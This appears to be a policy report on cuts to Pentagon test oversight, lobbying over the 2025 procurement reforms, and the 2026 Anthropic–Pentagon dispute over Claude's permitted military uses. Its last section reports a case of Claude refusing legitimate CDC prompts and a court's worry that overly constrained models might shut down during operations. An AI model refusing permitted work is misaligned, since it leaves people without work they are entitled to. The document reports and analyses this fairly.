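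| Aircraft | Future Tactical Unmanned Aircraft System, Air Launched Effects, Fire Scout, SkyTower II | MQ-25 Stingray, MQ-4C Triton | Collaborative Combat Aircraft |
| Land vehicles | Robotic Combat Vehicle, Autonomous Transport Vehicle | None | None |

The lists don't include reasons for the changes. Cancellations and mergers probably explain some of them, but if the Navy replaced its large and medium drone vessels with a new program, that program should have its own entry, and the 2025 list has none. DOT&E also kept reporting on at least one program that had left the list, Air Launched Effects (drones that other aircraft release in flight), which has a chapter in the office's annual report.

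The office still oversees autonomous weapons. The additions include the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the largest of the new autonomous weapon programs covered so far, and an entry for small surface vessels that may include boats like the GARC.

Many of the cheaper autonomous weapons were never on DOT&E's oversight list. Neither version of the list names the Switchblade, Altius or Ghost-X drones that the Pentagon bought through Replicator. According to Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025), the law requires DOT&E's oversight when a program's research and development costs more than $525 million in 2020 dollars, or when its procurement costs more than $3 billion. Replicator's roughly $1 billion was spread over about a dozen systems, so each was probably well below both thresholds.

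DOT&E can add smaller programs to its oversight at its discretion, but a short-staffed office has good reason not to. Directive 3000.09 still requires the services to test these weapons, but no independent office checks whether the tests were hard enough.

Oversight of the middle tier of acquisition has a similar gap. In February 2026 DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, even though Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight. GAO's published figures do not include the number overseen before the cuts, so they cannot show how much of the gap the reorganization caused. Action officers worried that the services could use this faster route to avoid operational and live-fire testing, but their concern is not evidence that any program chose it for that purpose.

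The reorganization also eliminated DOT&E's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and another for networks, space and missile defense. It created the position of technical director, who may have taken over some of the work on AI, but GAO's public summary does not identify a successor for emerging technologies. The loss comes at a bad time for testers of autonomous weapons because DOT&E had planned to extend its AI testing manual to reinforcement learning and generative AI. In its annual report, DOT&E promises to overhaul test policy and describes a need for "deep and broad" technical expertise, which will be hard to build with half as many civilian positions.

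### Whether independent testing causes delay

Hegseth said the reorganization would help troops "get what they need faster", according to DefenseScoop. Testing can delay a weapon because the program may have to wait for approval of its test plan or for space on a range. The trials also take time, and engineers must repair any faults they reveal. A smaller testing office could shorten some of the waiting, but it would not remove any faults in the weapon.

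GAO's 2025 audit of test policy attributed such delays partly to technical problems that programs discovered late, which suggests that testers don't cause all of them. The audit also found waste, such as long negotiations for contractors' data. Involving testers before the program signs the contract would remedy this, but it takes more of the testers' time at the start.

DOT&E also has limited power to stop a program. CBS News reported that no weapon can go into full production without the office's "signoff", but DOT&E's report need not be favorable, and the Pentagon went ahead with the F-35 fighter after an unfavorable report. A program office that proposes an inadequate test plan may lose months waiting for approval, and it will probably blame DOT&E for the delay.

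Cutting the staff could even make approvals slower, because Hegseth's memorandum did not change the law that requires them. Suppose the office could once review 10 test plans a month and received 8. If plans arrived at random and took varying amounts of time, a standard formula for queues gives an average of 1/(10 − 8), or half a month, from arrival to approval. Half the staff could review 5 plans a month. If the shorter list cut arrivals by 35%, as the number of programs fell, the office would receive 5.2. The backlog would then grow every month unless reviewers spent less time on each plan. (The numbers of plans are invented, but the reductions roughly match the office's.)

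In its annual report, DOT&E also proposed saving time by using data from a weapon's whole life, including the contractor's own tests. It wrote that the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing should shrink or disappear. This could avoid repeating expensive trials and expose faults while they are cheap to fix. But the contractor chooses many of the conditions in its own tests, and the law keeps contractors' employees out of operational testing for that reason. Evaluators who rely on a company's data need time to check how the company collected it and which trials it left out.

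These findings support involving testers earlier more strongly than they support having fewer of them. In *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*, an official told Bertrand that finding problems early is "much cheaper and faster." The official worked for the kind of organization under threat, but the history of the Sergeant York supports the point. The Army's limits on test data were meant to save time but helped delay production.

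### The alleged link to Golden Dome

Golden Dome is meant to stop many kinds of missiles with interceptors and sensors on the ground and in space. In May 2025 Trump put its cost at $175 billion and said the Pentagon would deliver it before his term ended. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that a system on that scale might cost more than $500 billion over 20 years. Either cost was far above the threshold for DOT&E's oversight.

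Bertrand reported for CNN that DOT&E circulated a memo at the end of April adding Golden Dome to its list. Days later, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk, asked the office for a meeting. Musk's company SpaceX was competing for work on Golden Dome. DOGE's representatives asked what the office did and seemed surprised that the law required much of it. Hegseth signed his order about a month after the memo.

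*Defense News* reported that the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome drew unusual scrutiny from officials, who feared it would slow the program and raise its cost and took their concerns to the White House. One source said the office had heard the program "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump". But the sources described Golden Dome as the final provocation after years of tension between the office and the military services.

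The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied the link, telling CNN that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome" and was about removing redundancies. The department later acknowledged in a reply to Warren that DOGE had taken part in the internal review behind the cuts. None of the published accounts shows that SpaceX asked for the cuts or influenced them.

The evidence for the allegation is moderate at best. Two news organizations reported it, citing several officials, and the timing is consistent with it. But the sources were anonymous, some may have been defending their jobs, and the two organizations may have spoken to the same people. No published document connects Hegseth's decision to Golden Dome. The administration was also cutting staff across the government, so it might have reduced the office anyway.

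The later evidence is mixed. Quade wrote to Warren in August that DOT&E would work with others to decide the "appropriate level of oversight" for Golden Dome, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025). Golden Dome was still on the list at the end of September, which is evidence against a simple plan to exempt it. The space and strategic warfare unit also grew from three positions in June to nine in January. But a program can stay on the list and get little attention. The lawmakers noted that DOT&E had dropped several missile-warning and satellite programs that might become parts of Golden Dome, and testing the whole system requires knowing how well each part works.

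A Golden Dome contractor could gain from weaker oversight if its product had expensive faults, but not if it had a reliable interceptor to demonstrate. The companies' interests alone are therefore not enough to identify who wanted the cuts.

### Less public information and a dispute with Congress

In July 2026 DOT&E also made its findings harder to access. Its *T&E Oversight List* (2026) is now available only to people with a military access card, although the office had released a public version in May. On July 30 the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports, according to POGO. The Pentagon called this a "proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. But the reports were unclassified, and POGO found them still on the same website in mid-August, available to anyone who knew the addresses. Removing the links would therefore make the reports harder for ordinary readers to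 find, but little harder for an enemy's intelligence service.

POGO argues that the removal appears to violate laws that require an unclassified annual report and public posting of reports to Congress. Publishing the reports also affects contractors' incentives, because a company has to explain a failed operational test to Congress, investors and foreign buyers, but can advertise a pass as an independent finding. Both effects weaken when few people can read the results.

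Congress has tried to protect the office. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties and to pay for support from research centers such as IDA. But the administration's fiscal 2027 request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, making it hard for the office to take on the extra duties in the Senate committee's draft rules.

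Congress also told DOT&E to report on the effects of the reorganization within 60 days of the fiscal 2026 spending law's enactment. The office had not reported by May 2026. In June it was still analyzing its workforce and workload, which might have informed the layoffs had it been done more than a year earlier. GAO made no formal recommendations but asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programs, and whether DOT&E's director has enough authority over staffing. An explicit requirement would make it harder to avoid scrutiny by choosing a faster purchasing route, but it would also add programs to a list the staff already struggle to cover.

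On August 12, 2026, Warren and Norcross sent Hegseth another letter, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). They urged him to reverse the cuts and restore the reports to the website, and asked him to answer 26 questions by August 26. They requested the analysis behind the promised savings and any studies by DOGE. They also asked how the Pentagon had accounted for reductions in the services' own testing. Such reductions would weaken the argument that DOT&E duplicates that testing. Finally, they asked whether defense companies had helped decide which programs would leave the oversight list. None of the audits or press accounts identifies a company that did, but a full answer would be the most direct evidence yet.

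## The 2025 procurement overhaul and the companies that lobbied on it

The cuts to DOT&E were an early part of a larger change in how the Pentagon buys weapons. On November 7, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of military purchasing, and in December President Donald Trump signed a defense law that changed many of the statutes governing it. Hegseth said in a speech quoted by Military Times, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that a program wastes money on something that doesn't work, and operational risk is the chance that troops go to war without the weapons they need or with weapons that fail.

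The Air Force used the same argument to defend the April 2026 crash of a pilotless fighter. That argument holds only if programs finish their tests. The 2025 reforms encourage more trials but reduce outside scrutiny of them. Established contractors and newer firms both lobbied as Congress wrote the law, and public records show their spending in more detail than their requests.

### What Congress changed

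Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and Adam Smith, its senior Democrat, sponsored the Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery (SPEED) Act. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed the FoRGED Act. Both committees put their reforms into the annual defense authorization bill for fiscal 2026. The Senate version would have repealed or amended more than 100 provisions of law, according to Wicker's committee.

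Committee leaders negotiated a final text to reconcile the two chambers' bills without setting up a formal conference committee, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. Field (2025) notes in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA* that they dropped some of the more ambitious reforms.

The final act requires the Pentagon to look for off-the-shelf commercial products before it pays for a custom design, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Reforming Acquisition to Deliver for Our Warfighters*. The act also puts related programs under a single "portfolio acquisition executive" and exempts smaller programs from some regulations. The preference for commercial products affects testing because the seller usually controls the early test data.

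The committee's summary lists no change to operational testing, and another part of the act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E. But the summary does not specify which regulations no longer apply to smaller programs. If these include the rules for major programs, the law will require operational tests for fewer weapons before full production.

### What the Pentagon changed

Trump ordered a purchasing reform in April 2025. Hegseth's Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, responded in November with a strategy and three memoranda (the Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform*). Its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* contains most of the provisions that affect testing, commercial buying and technical data. The last column of the table is an inference from the text, because most of the changes are too new to have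 measurable results.

| Subject | Change in the strategy | Likely effect on finding faults |
|---|---|---|
| Test oversight | The services oversee testing for most programs | Fewer outside checks on a service's judgment of its own weapon |
| Certification | More "self and third-party certifications for mature vendors" | Less repeated work on proven products, but more reliance on the seller |
| Test equipment | More ranges, staff, simulation and automated tests | More trials, and earlier ones |
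| Requirements | Buy what is available quickly, even if it misses some requirements | Fewer fixed specifications to verify |
| Commercial buying | Commercial products and flexible agreements become the usual choice | More of the early test data belongs to the company |
| Middle tier of acquisition | Lower-level officials approve programs, and regular advisory boards end | Fewer people to notice immature technology at the start |
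| Program managers | Longer terms in the job | Managers are more likely to face the faults they missed |
| Technical data | Programs buy repair data while companies are still competing | Better access for testers, if the contracts cover test records too |

Several of these changes could improve testing. Companies have struggled to get time on realistic ranges, and managers who stay longer have less reason to leave faults for their successors. The department also wrote that speed "must not compromise" technical excellence.

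Self-certification is the most worrying change. The strategy mentions self-certification by mature vendors in one clause about test infrastructure, but does not define "mature" or list the tests these vendors could certify. Self-certification could work well for a battery that thousands of customers already use, but for target-recognition software it would let the company that chose the test images decide whether the result was good enough.

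Buying weapons that miss some requirements also makes realistic trials more important, because testers have less to verify without a detailed specification. The strategy therefore needs more operational testing, but it reduces independent oversight of that testing.

An earlier draft of the overhaul would also have penalized contractors "proportionally" for delays, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Such a penalty gives a firm a reason to test early, while it still has time for repairs. But near the delivery date, it gives the firm a reason to avoid finding faults, as an expiring production option does.

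### Who lobbied and what they spent

US law requires organizations that lobby Congress to report every quarter how much they spent and which bills and topics they raised, but not what positions they took. The number of lobbying filings on defense rose 14% from 2024 to 2025, according to Bloomberg Government.

Established contractors spend the most on lobbying. Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls together spent about $21.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *$1.5 Trillion Pentagon Budget Benefits Top Contractors*. Lockheed alone spends more than $4 million a quarter, and its lobbying topics included the SPEED Act, according to Legis1, a service that summarizes the filings. Congress.wiki's *2025 second_quarter Filing* (2025) reproduces an aerospace and weapons company's lobbying report that lists both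 reform bills and "data rights issues".

Newer companies spend less on lobbying, but some are catching up. Palantir spent $1.64 million in the second quarter of 2025 and $2.08 million a year later, according to Legis1. Anduril (2026) reported $460,000 for the second quarter of 2026 and listed "acquisition policy" among its topics, as it had in late 2025 (Congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing*). That total covers six subject areas, including border surveillance towers and arms exports, so the share spent on acquisition policy is unknown.

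A bill number also doesn't always show what a company lobbied on. H.R. 3838 was the number of both the SPEED Act and the House's entire defense authorization bill. Hopper's *Lobbying Report* (2025), filed for a San Diego drone maker that is evidently General Atomics, cites H.R. 3838 repeatedly in connection with drones, sensors, satellites, and purchasing and research programs. The report is probably not evidence of lobbying on the SPEED Act's reforms.

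Company executives also donate to the lawmakers who write these bills. Military Times (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 Rogers received $68,000 from the defense industry, including $7,000 from Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey. Smith received nearly $130,000, including $7,000 from Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf. The fiscal 2026 act was already law, so these donations cannot have changed its text, but donors may have wanted to reward the sponsors or gain access for the next bill. Greg Williams of POGO cautioned that donations do not translate directly into contracts.

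### Where the companies' interests differed

Newer firms have much to gain from rules that favor finished commercial products, because they already have some to sell. Established contractors have more existing business to protect. Hartung and Semler's *Profits of War* reports that five of them received $771 billion in Pentagon contracts from 2020 to 2024, about a third of everything the department paid to private firms. Breaking Defense expected the draft overhaul to trouble these companies because of its delay penalties and its efforts to attract private investors.

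Parry Labs, one of the newer firms, lobbied on the SPEED Act's requirements for open architecture, according to Legis1. An open architecture, like the one the Air Force uses for its pilotless fighters, lets a newcomer compete to supply one part of a weapon, but a contractor that controls the whole weapon may lose some work. The two groups therefore plausibly wanted opposite things, but the filings do not confirm this.

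There is much better evidence of a conflict over technical data, mainly between the contractors' trade groups and the people who repair equipment. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Republican, wrote Section 836 of the Senate bill, which would have barred the Pentagon, with some exceptions, from signing a contract unless the company supplied the data needed to operate and maintain the equipment. Roll Call's *Defense contractors fight back against NDAA repair language* (2025) describes the campaign to defeat the section.

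Eric Fanning, head of the Aerospace Industries Association, argued that the rule would "cripple innovation". His association objected that it would require companies to share software and diagnostic tools with the government and outside firms. The Professional Services Council, another trade group, warned that commercial companies would stay away if they had to give up their "crown jewels". Both arguments have some force, especially for companies that pay for their own research. The trade groups preferred a House provision called "data as a service", under which contractors would keep the data and the military would pay for access.

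Consumer, oversight and veterans' groups wanted the military to hold the data itself. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025) published a letter co-signed by POGO, the consumer group U.S. PIRG, the veterans' group Chamberlain Network and two associations for makers of vehicle equipment. They argued that troops may have no network connection when something breaks. With Honor, a group that works with veterans in Congress, also asked negotiators to keep the repair provisions. Small manufacturers that hope to supply parts made the same request in SEMA's *Support for the Warrior Right to Repair Act* (2025). The split among businesses was therefore not simply between old and new defense firms.

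Besides asking for repair data, POGO opposed the SPEED Act and supported DOT&E, according to Amey's *Lobbying Report* (2025), filed for the group. It also supported the Truth in Negotiations Act, which requires contractors to disclose accurate cost data on large contracts without enough competition. Under its strategy, the Pentagon aims to apply that law less often.

In December 2025 negotiators removed the Senate's repair rule. Warren and Sheehy blamed a system defended by "career bureaucrats and corporate interests" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Sheehy Blast Removal of Right to Repair from NDAA* (2025)). The House committee's summary of the final act does not mention data as a service, the alternative contractors preferred, so they seem to have avoided the rule without winning that alternative. Later disclosures showed that companies outside the traditional arms industry,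 including John Deere, Garmin and Philips, had also lobbied on the bill, and that some of the lobbying concerned repair (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026)). Warren and Sheehy persuaded the Senate committee to put repair provisions into its fiscal 2027 draft (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Morning Defense* (2026)).

The rule would have helped testers only indirectly. Repair data includes manuals and diagnostic software, but probably not the images used to train a target-recognition program or the company's records of failed trials. Still, mechanics with full diagnostic access could find faults in the field that a company had missed or not reported. The dispute also shows how hard companies fight to keep data from a buyer who did not ask for it in the original contract.

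### Officials who move between government and suppliers

Companies gain expertise and contacts by hiring former officials. GAO reported in 2021 that 14 large defense contractors had employed about 1,700 former senior and acquisition officials in 2019, all of whom had left the Pentagon within the previous five years. More recent figures come from individual companies' lobbying reports and mostly cover former congressional staff. In the filing that appears to be General Atomics', 8 of the 10 defense lobbyists list past government jobs. One was the Air Force's liaison to the Senate until 2024, and the company lobbied the Air Force, among other agencies.

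Anduril's filing names six lobbyists and lists past government jobs for only one, who had worked for a senator and a Senate committee. The other five may also have held government jobs, since companies normally disclose such jobs only when they first list a lobbyist.

Several rules limit these moves:

- Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific contract or dispute that they worked on personally and substantially.
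- Generals and admirals may not lobby the Pentagon for one or two years after they leave, depending on rank.
- Officials who made certain decisions on contracts above $10 million may not accept pay from that contractor for a year.
- Officials who arrive from a company must normally stay out of matters involving it for a year.

These rules restrict particular kinds of work but do not ban former officials from joining contractors. A retired program manager can often advise a company on how the Pentagon tests weapons, as long as someone else contacts the government. That advice may help the company prepare a better weapon for the test or negotiate an easier test.

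The overhaul encourages more movement between government and industry. The department plans regular rotations and wants senior executives to advise it on production, and the new law expands an exchange program. A tester who has worked for a software company may know where its software is likely to have faults, but an official who expects to return to a company has a reason not to offend it. Public evidence does not show how often either happens.

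### The case for speed

Slow purchasing can kill people, because troops without a defense against drones will suffer losses that a finished but imperfect weapon might have prevented. The House committee argued that if a weapon takes a decade to arrive, the threat will have changed and the technology will be out of date. A commentary by the Council on Foreign Relations similarly argues that when the United States had an uncontested technological lead, its main risks were overspending and moving too fast for the services, but that falling behind is now the greater danger. The war in Ukraine supports this argument, since both sides change their drones and jammers far more often than a traditional program updates a weapon.

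The old rules also favored companies that could afford to comply with them. According to the Pentagon's strategy, 51 major suppliers have merged into five since the Cold War. A start-up with a good drone may run out of money during years of studies and approvals, before the military ever tests the drone.

The value of speed depends on how urgently troops need the weapon. In an invented example, a new defense would save five soldiers a month, and a realistic test would delay it by four months, so 20 soldiers would die during the delay. If the test has a 30% chance of finding a fault, it saves lives on average only if the fault would kill more than about 67 people. In peacetime the delay doesn't directly cause deaths, so the test is worth running even if the possible fault is much less dangerous, although a weapon that arrives sooner might help deter a war. The military can also partly avoid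 choosing between speed and testing by giving early copies to troops who need them while testing continues.

This case does not require weaker testing. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary warns that the reforms will fail if they undermine the tests that show whether new weapons work. An army that replaces its drones every few months needs quick, reliable test results to tell whether the new version is better.

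### How the fast programs performed

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, supports the complaint that procurement is slow. The average major program now takes more than 12 years to deliver a capability. Army Times (2026) reports that costs rose for 46 of 72 programs, by a total of $122 billion, and fell for 16, by a total of $47 billion.

But the middle tier, which Congress created for speed, has often been slow as well. The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of its most expensive middle-tier programs. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the route with immature technology, which still needed substantial development. Seven of the eight programs GAO examined on the route in 2026 still had immature technology. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that these programs continue to exceed their five-year limit. A year earlier, GAO had found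 that none of the seven former middle-tier programs it reviewed was ready for production, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report*.

According to GAO, these programs took longer because they began before the technology was ready. Cutting tests would not have made the technology ready and could have hidden the problem until production. GAO recommended that fast programs start only with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

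The findings do not prove that the fast route failed. Nobody knows how long the same programs would have taken under the old rules, and officials may have chosen the fast route for unusually difficult weapons. GAO also concentrates on the most expensive programs, so its findings offer little evidence about a small order of drones from a company that has already built them.

The overhaul may make immature technology harder to notice. The Pentagon is replacing the regular advisory boards for middle-tier programs with a digital system that flags worrying data on cost, schedule and performance. The system could work faster than a board. But GAO found that several major programs had delayed interim steps while keeping their delivery dates unchanged. If middle-tier programs did the same, a system that compared only official delivery dates would show no delay. To catch it, the system would need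 to track interim steps and test results, and the office reporting them would still have an incentive to be optimistic.

### Whether lobbying weakened the testing rules

Hegseth cut DOT&E in May 2025, months before Congress finished the law, and much of the later change in test oversight came from his own department. This weakens the simplest claim, that companies persuaded Congress to reduce testing. Companies also lobby the executive branch, and Anduril's 2026 filing lists the Pentagon, the National Security Council and the White House budget office. But that filing covers a period after the overhaul, and no public evidence shows that Anduril or another company asked Hegseth for the cuts.

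Neither Anduril's nor General Atomics' lobbying filing mentions testing policy. The filing from POGO, which wanted to protect the testing office, does. A company could still raise testing under a broad heading such as "acquisition policy", so a filing that omits it is only weak evidence that the company didn't discuss it. Defense firms have complained for years about slow, bureaucratic purchasing. The overhaul gave them much of what they wanted, but the administration had its own reasons to want faster purchasing and smaller offices.

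The evidence of influence is stronger for the repair rule. Trade groups publicly opposed the rule, proposed an alternative and explained what the rule would cost their members. Committee leaders then removed it from the bill. The White House also had reservations, though. It supported the rule's intent but wanted changes to protect companies' intellectual property. The negotiators may have needed more time to write a workable version, or they may have given in to pressure.

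Lobbying reports can show that a company paid people to raise a subject with particular institutions, but not which wording it proposed or whether an official accepted it. Companies' draft provisions and records of meetings would be much better evidence, especially if the final wording matched a company's draft. Without such records, it is reasonable to think that lobbying helped defeat the repair rule, but it remains unproven that lobbying caused the weaker oversight of testing.

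## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic, a San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company and declared it a supply chain risk. Two courts have since disagreed about that label, and the litigation was still open in late November.

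Claude is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and use other programs to carry out tasks. Anthropic built it as a general-purpose product, not to the specification of any weapon.

### "Any lawful use"

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the negotiations in detail. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded the two disputed uses. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

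In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing how the military runs operations. In a public statement on February 26, he said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

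Besides its concerns about reliability, Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and it worried that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The court's account of the emails includes no error rates for Claude in any military task, so outsiders cannot check the company's claim about its reliability in weapons. But Anthropic risked losing a large customer by making that claim, which is some evidence that it was sincere.

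The Pentagon answered that the government decides, within the law, how to use what it buys. Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that his concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote that Anthropic's terms would give it an "operational veto". His best evidence was a December meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders expected the military to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" anyway, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station.

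The objection to a company veto is reasonable because elected governments answer for the use of force, and a commander cannot wait for a company's approval during an attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, stressed the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

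But a use can be lawful even if the software is unreliable, because the law sets no maximum error rate for a weapon. An "any lawful use" clause therefore establishes who decides, but not whether the software works. A permanent ban is also a crude substitute for testing, because it would still apply after good trials had shown that a particular use was safe. The two sides could have agreed to lift the limit on weapons once a system passed an independent test.

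### The designation and the lawsuits

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that this order had no basis in statute. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael, who had written the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

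Hegseth had relied on two different laws, which sent the dispute to two courts.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, U.S. Code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
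| First ruling | March 26: blocks the government's actions | April 8: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | Yes | No; the cause was its refusal of a contract term |

The government changed its account of the danger during the case. Michael first told the San Francisco court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, which the government did not rebut. The government then argued that the company might corrupt a later version. Lin found no basis for expecting sabotage from a supplier that had stated its objections openly.

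The appeals court's majority took the risk from new versions more seriously. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't rely on AI "trapped in amber". The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

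The majority also feared the opposite kind of unreliability, "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A milder problem of this kind occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency with good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, and Anthropic had to help fix it. But testers can treat unwanted refusals like any other fault and measure how often they happen.

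On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. There appears to be no public settlement. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said by June, before the case was resolved, that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single provider.

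### What rival companies accepted

JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, reached a new agreement with the Pentagon after the dispute. Hegseth's January order would require that contract to allow "any lawful use" too. OpenAI reportedly kept some kind of "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he was writing about a rival hours after losing the Pentagon as a customer. If Hegseth's remark at the February meeting was accurate, other suppliers had accepted the Pentagon's position without complaint.

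Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google signed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Competition for these contracts could reward a company for saying less about its models' limits, because a supplier that warns of them may lose to one that doesn't. The buyer can prevent this only by testing the models itself, which would reveal the limits whether or not a supplier mentioned them.

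### Who tests a general-purpose model

The military and its contractors test Claude before using it. The fullest description of this testing comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and the government relied on the same description in its arguments. According to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers check the security of each new version Anthropic delivers and evaluate its behavior before approving it for operational use. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and with a baseline. Anthropic answers questions but does not run or supervise the evaluation.

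This arrangement is more independent than many in the weapons business, where the contractor often supplies the early test data. It is also relevant to the fear of a corrupted update. Lin noted that the government had not explained in its record why tests of each new version would fail to find hidden biases. Testers could miss a well-hidden bias, but that is true of software from any supplier.

The court's description gives no scores, error rates or pass marks, and it covers only the model, not a weapon that contains it. If a contractor builds a language model into a weapon, Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of the whole weapon. If the model only suggests targets to an officer, the program may not count as a weapon, in which case those testing rules would not apply. DOT&E's manual on testing AI is little help in either case because it leaves out generative AI, which includes Claude.

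Prompts that imitate office work are also weak evidence about targeting. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model answers even 1,000 realistic targeting prompts without a serious error. By the arithmetic in the first section, its true error rate could still be 0.3%, so it could make up to 30 serious errors a day if units sent it 10,000 such prompts daily. Even the 0.3% would be too optimistic unless the test included the bad photographs, false reports and enemy deception that make targeting difficult.

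In NSPM-11, issued in June, Trump ordered standard methods for testing AI, due by October 3. According to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the White House reviews the methods before publication "where appropriate", so the public may never see some of them.

### The new rules for suppliers

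NSPM-11 also turned much of the Pentagon's position in the dispute into general policy. According to Crowell & Moring, contracts must ensure that no company can block, disable, weaken or substantially change an AI system that national security agencies rely on. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. They may end a contract for the government's convenience or for default. Termination for default treats the supplier as having broken the contract and can damage its chances of winning others.

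Officials can defend these rules as protecting continuity of service. A missile's maker cannot switch it off after the sale, and soldiers need the same assurance about software. For Claude, the first rule largely describes the existing arrangement, since Anthropic already cannot alter an installed model. The rule could also help testers by preventing suppliers from adding untested updates to fielded systems. The law firm's summary mentions no ban on reporting faults. The memorandum also requires AI to be reliable, so a company that repeatedly hid faults would be acting against the policy.

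This defense is convincing for the rule on disabling systems but less so for the rule on termination. A company that finds a serious fault after delivery can no longer protect itself by withdrawing the product. It has to persuade the customer to stop using the product, and a warning that a model is not safe for some purpose sounds much like the position that got Anthropic excluded.

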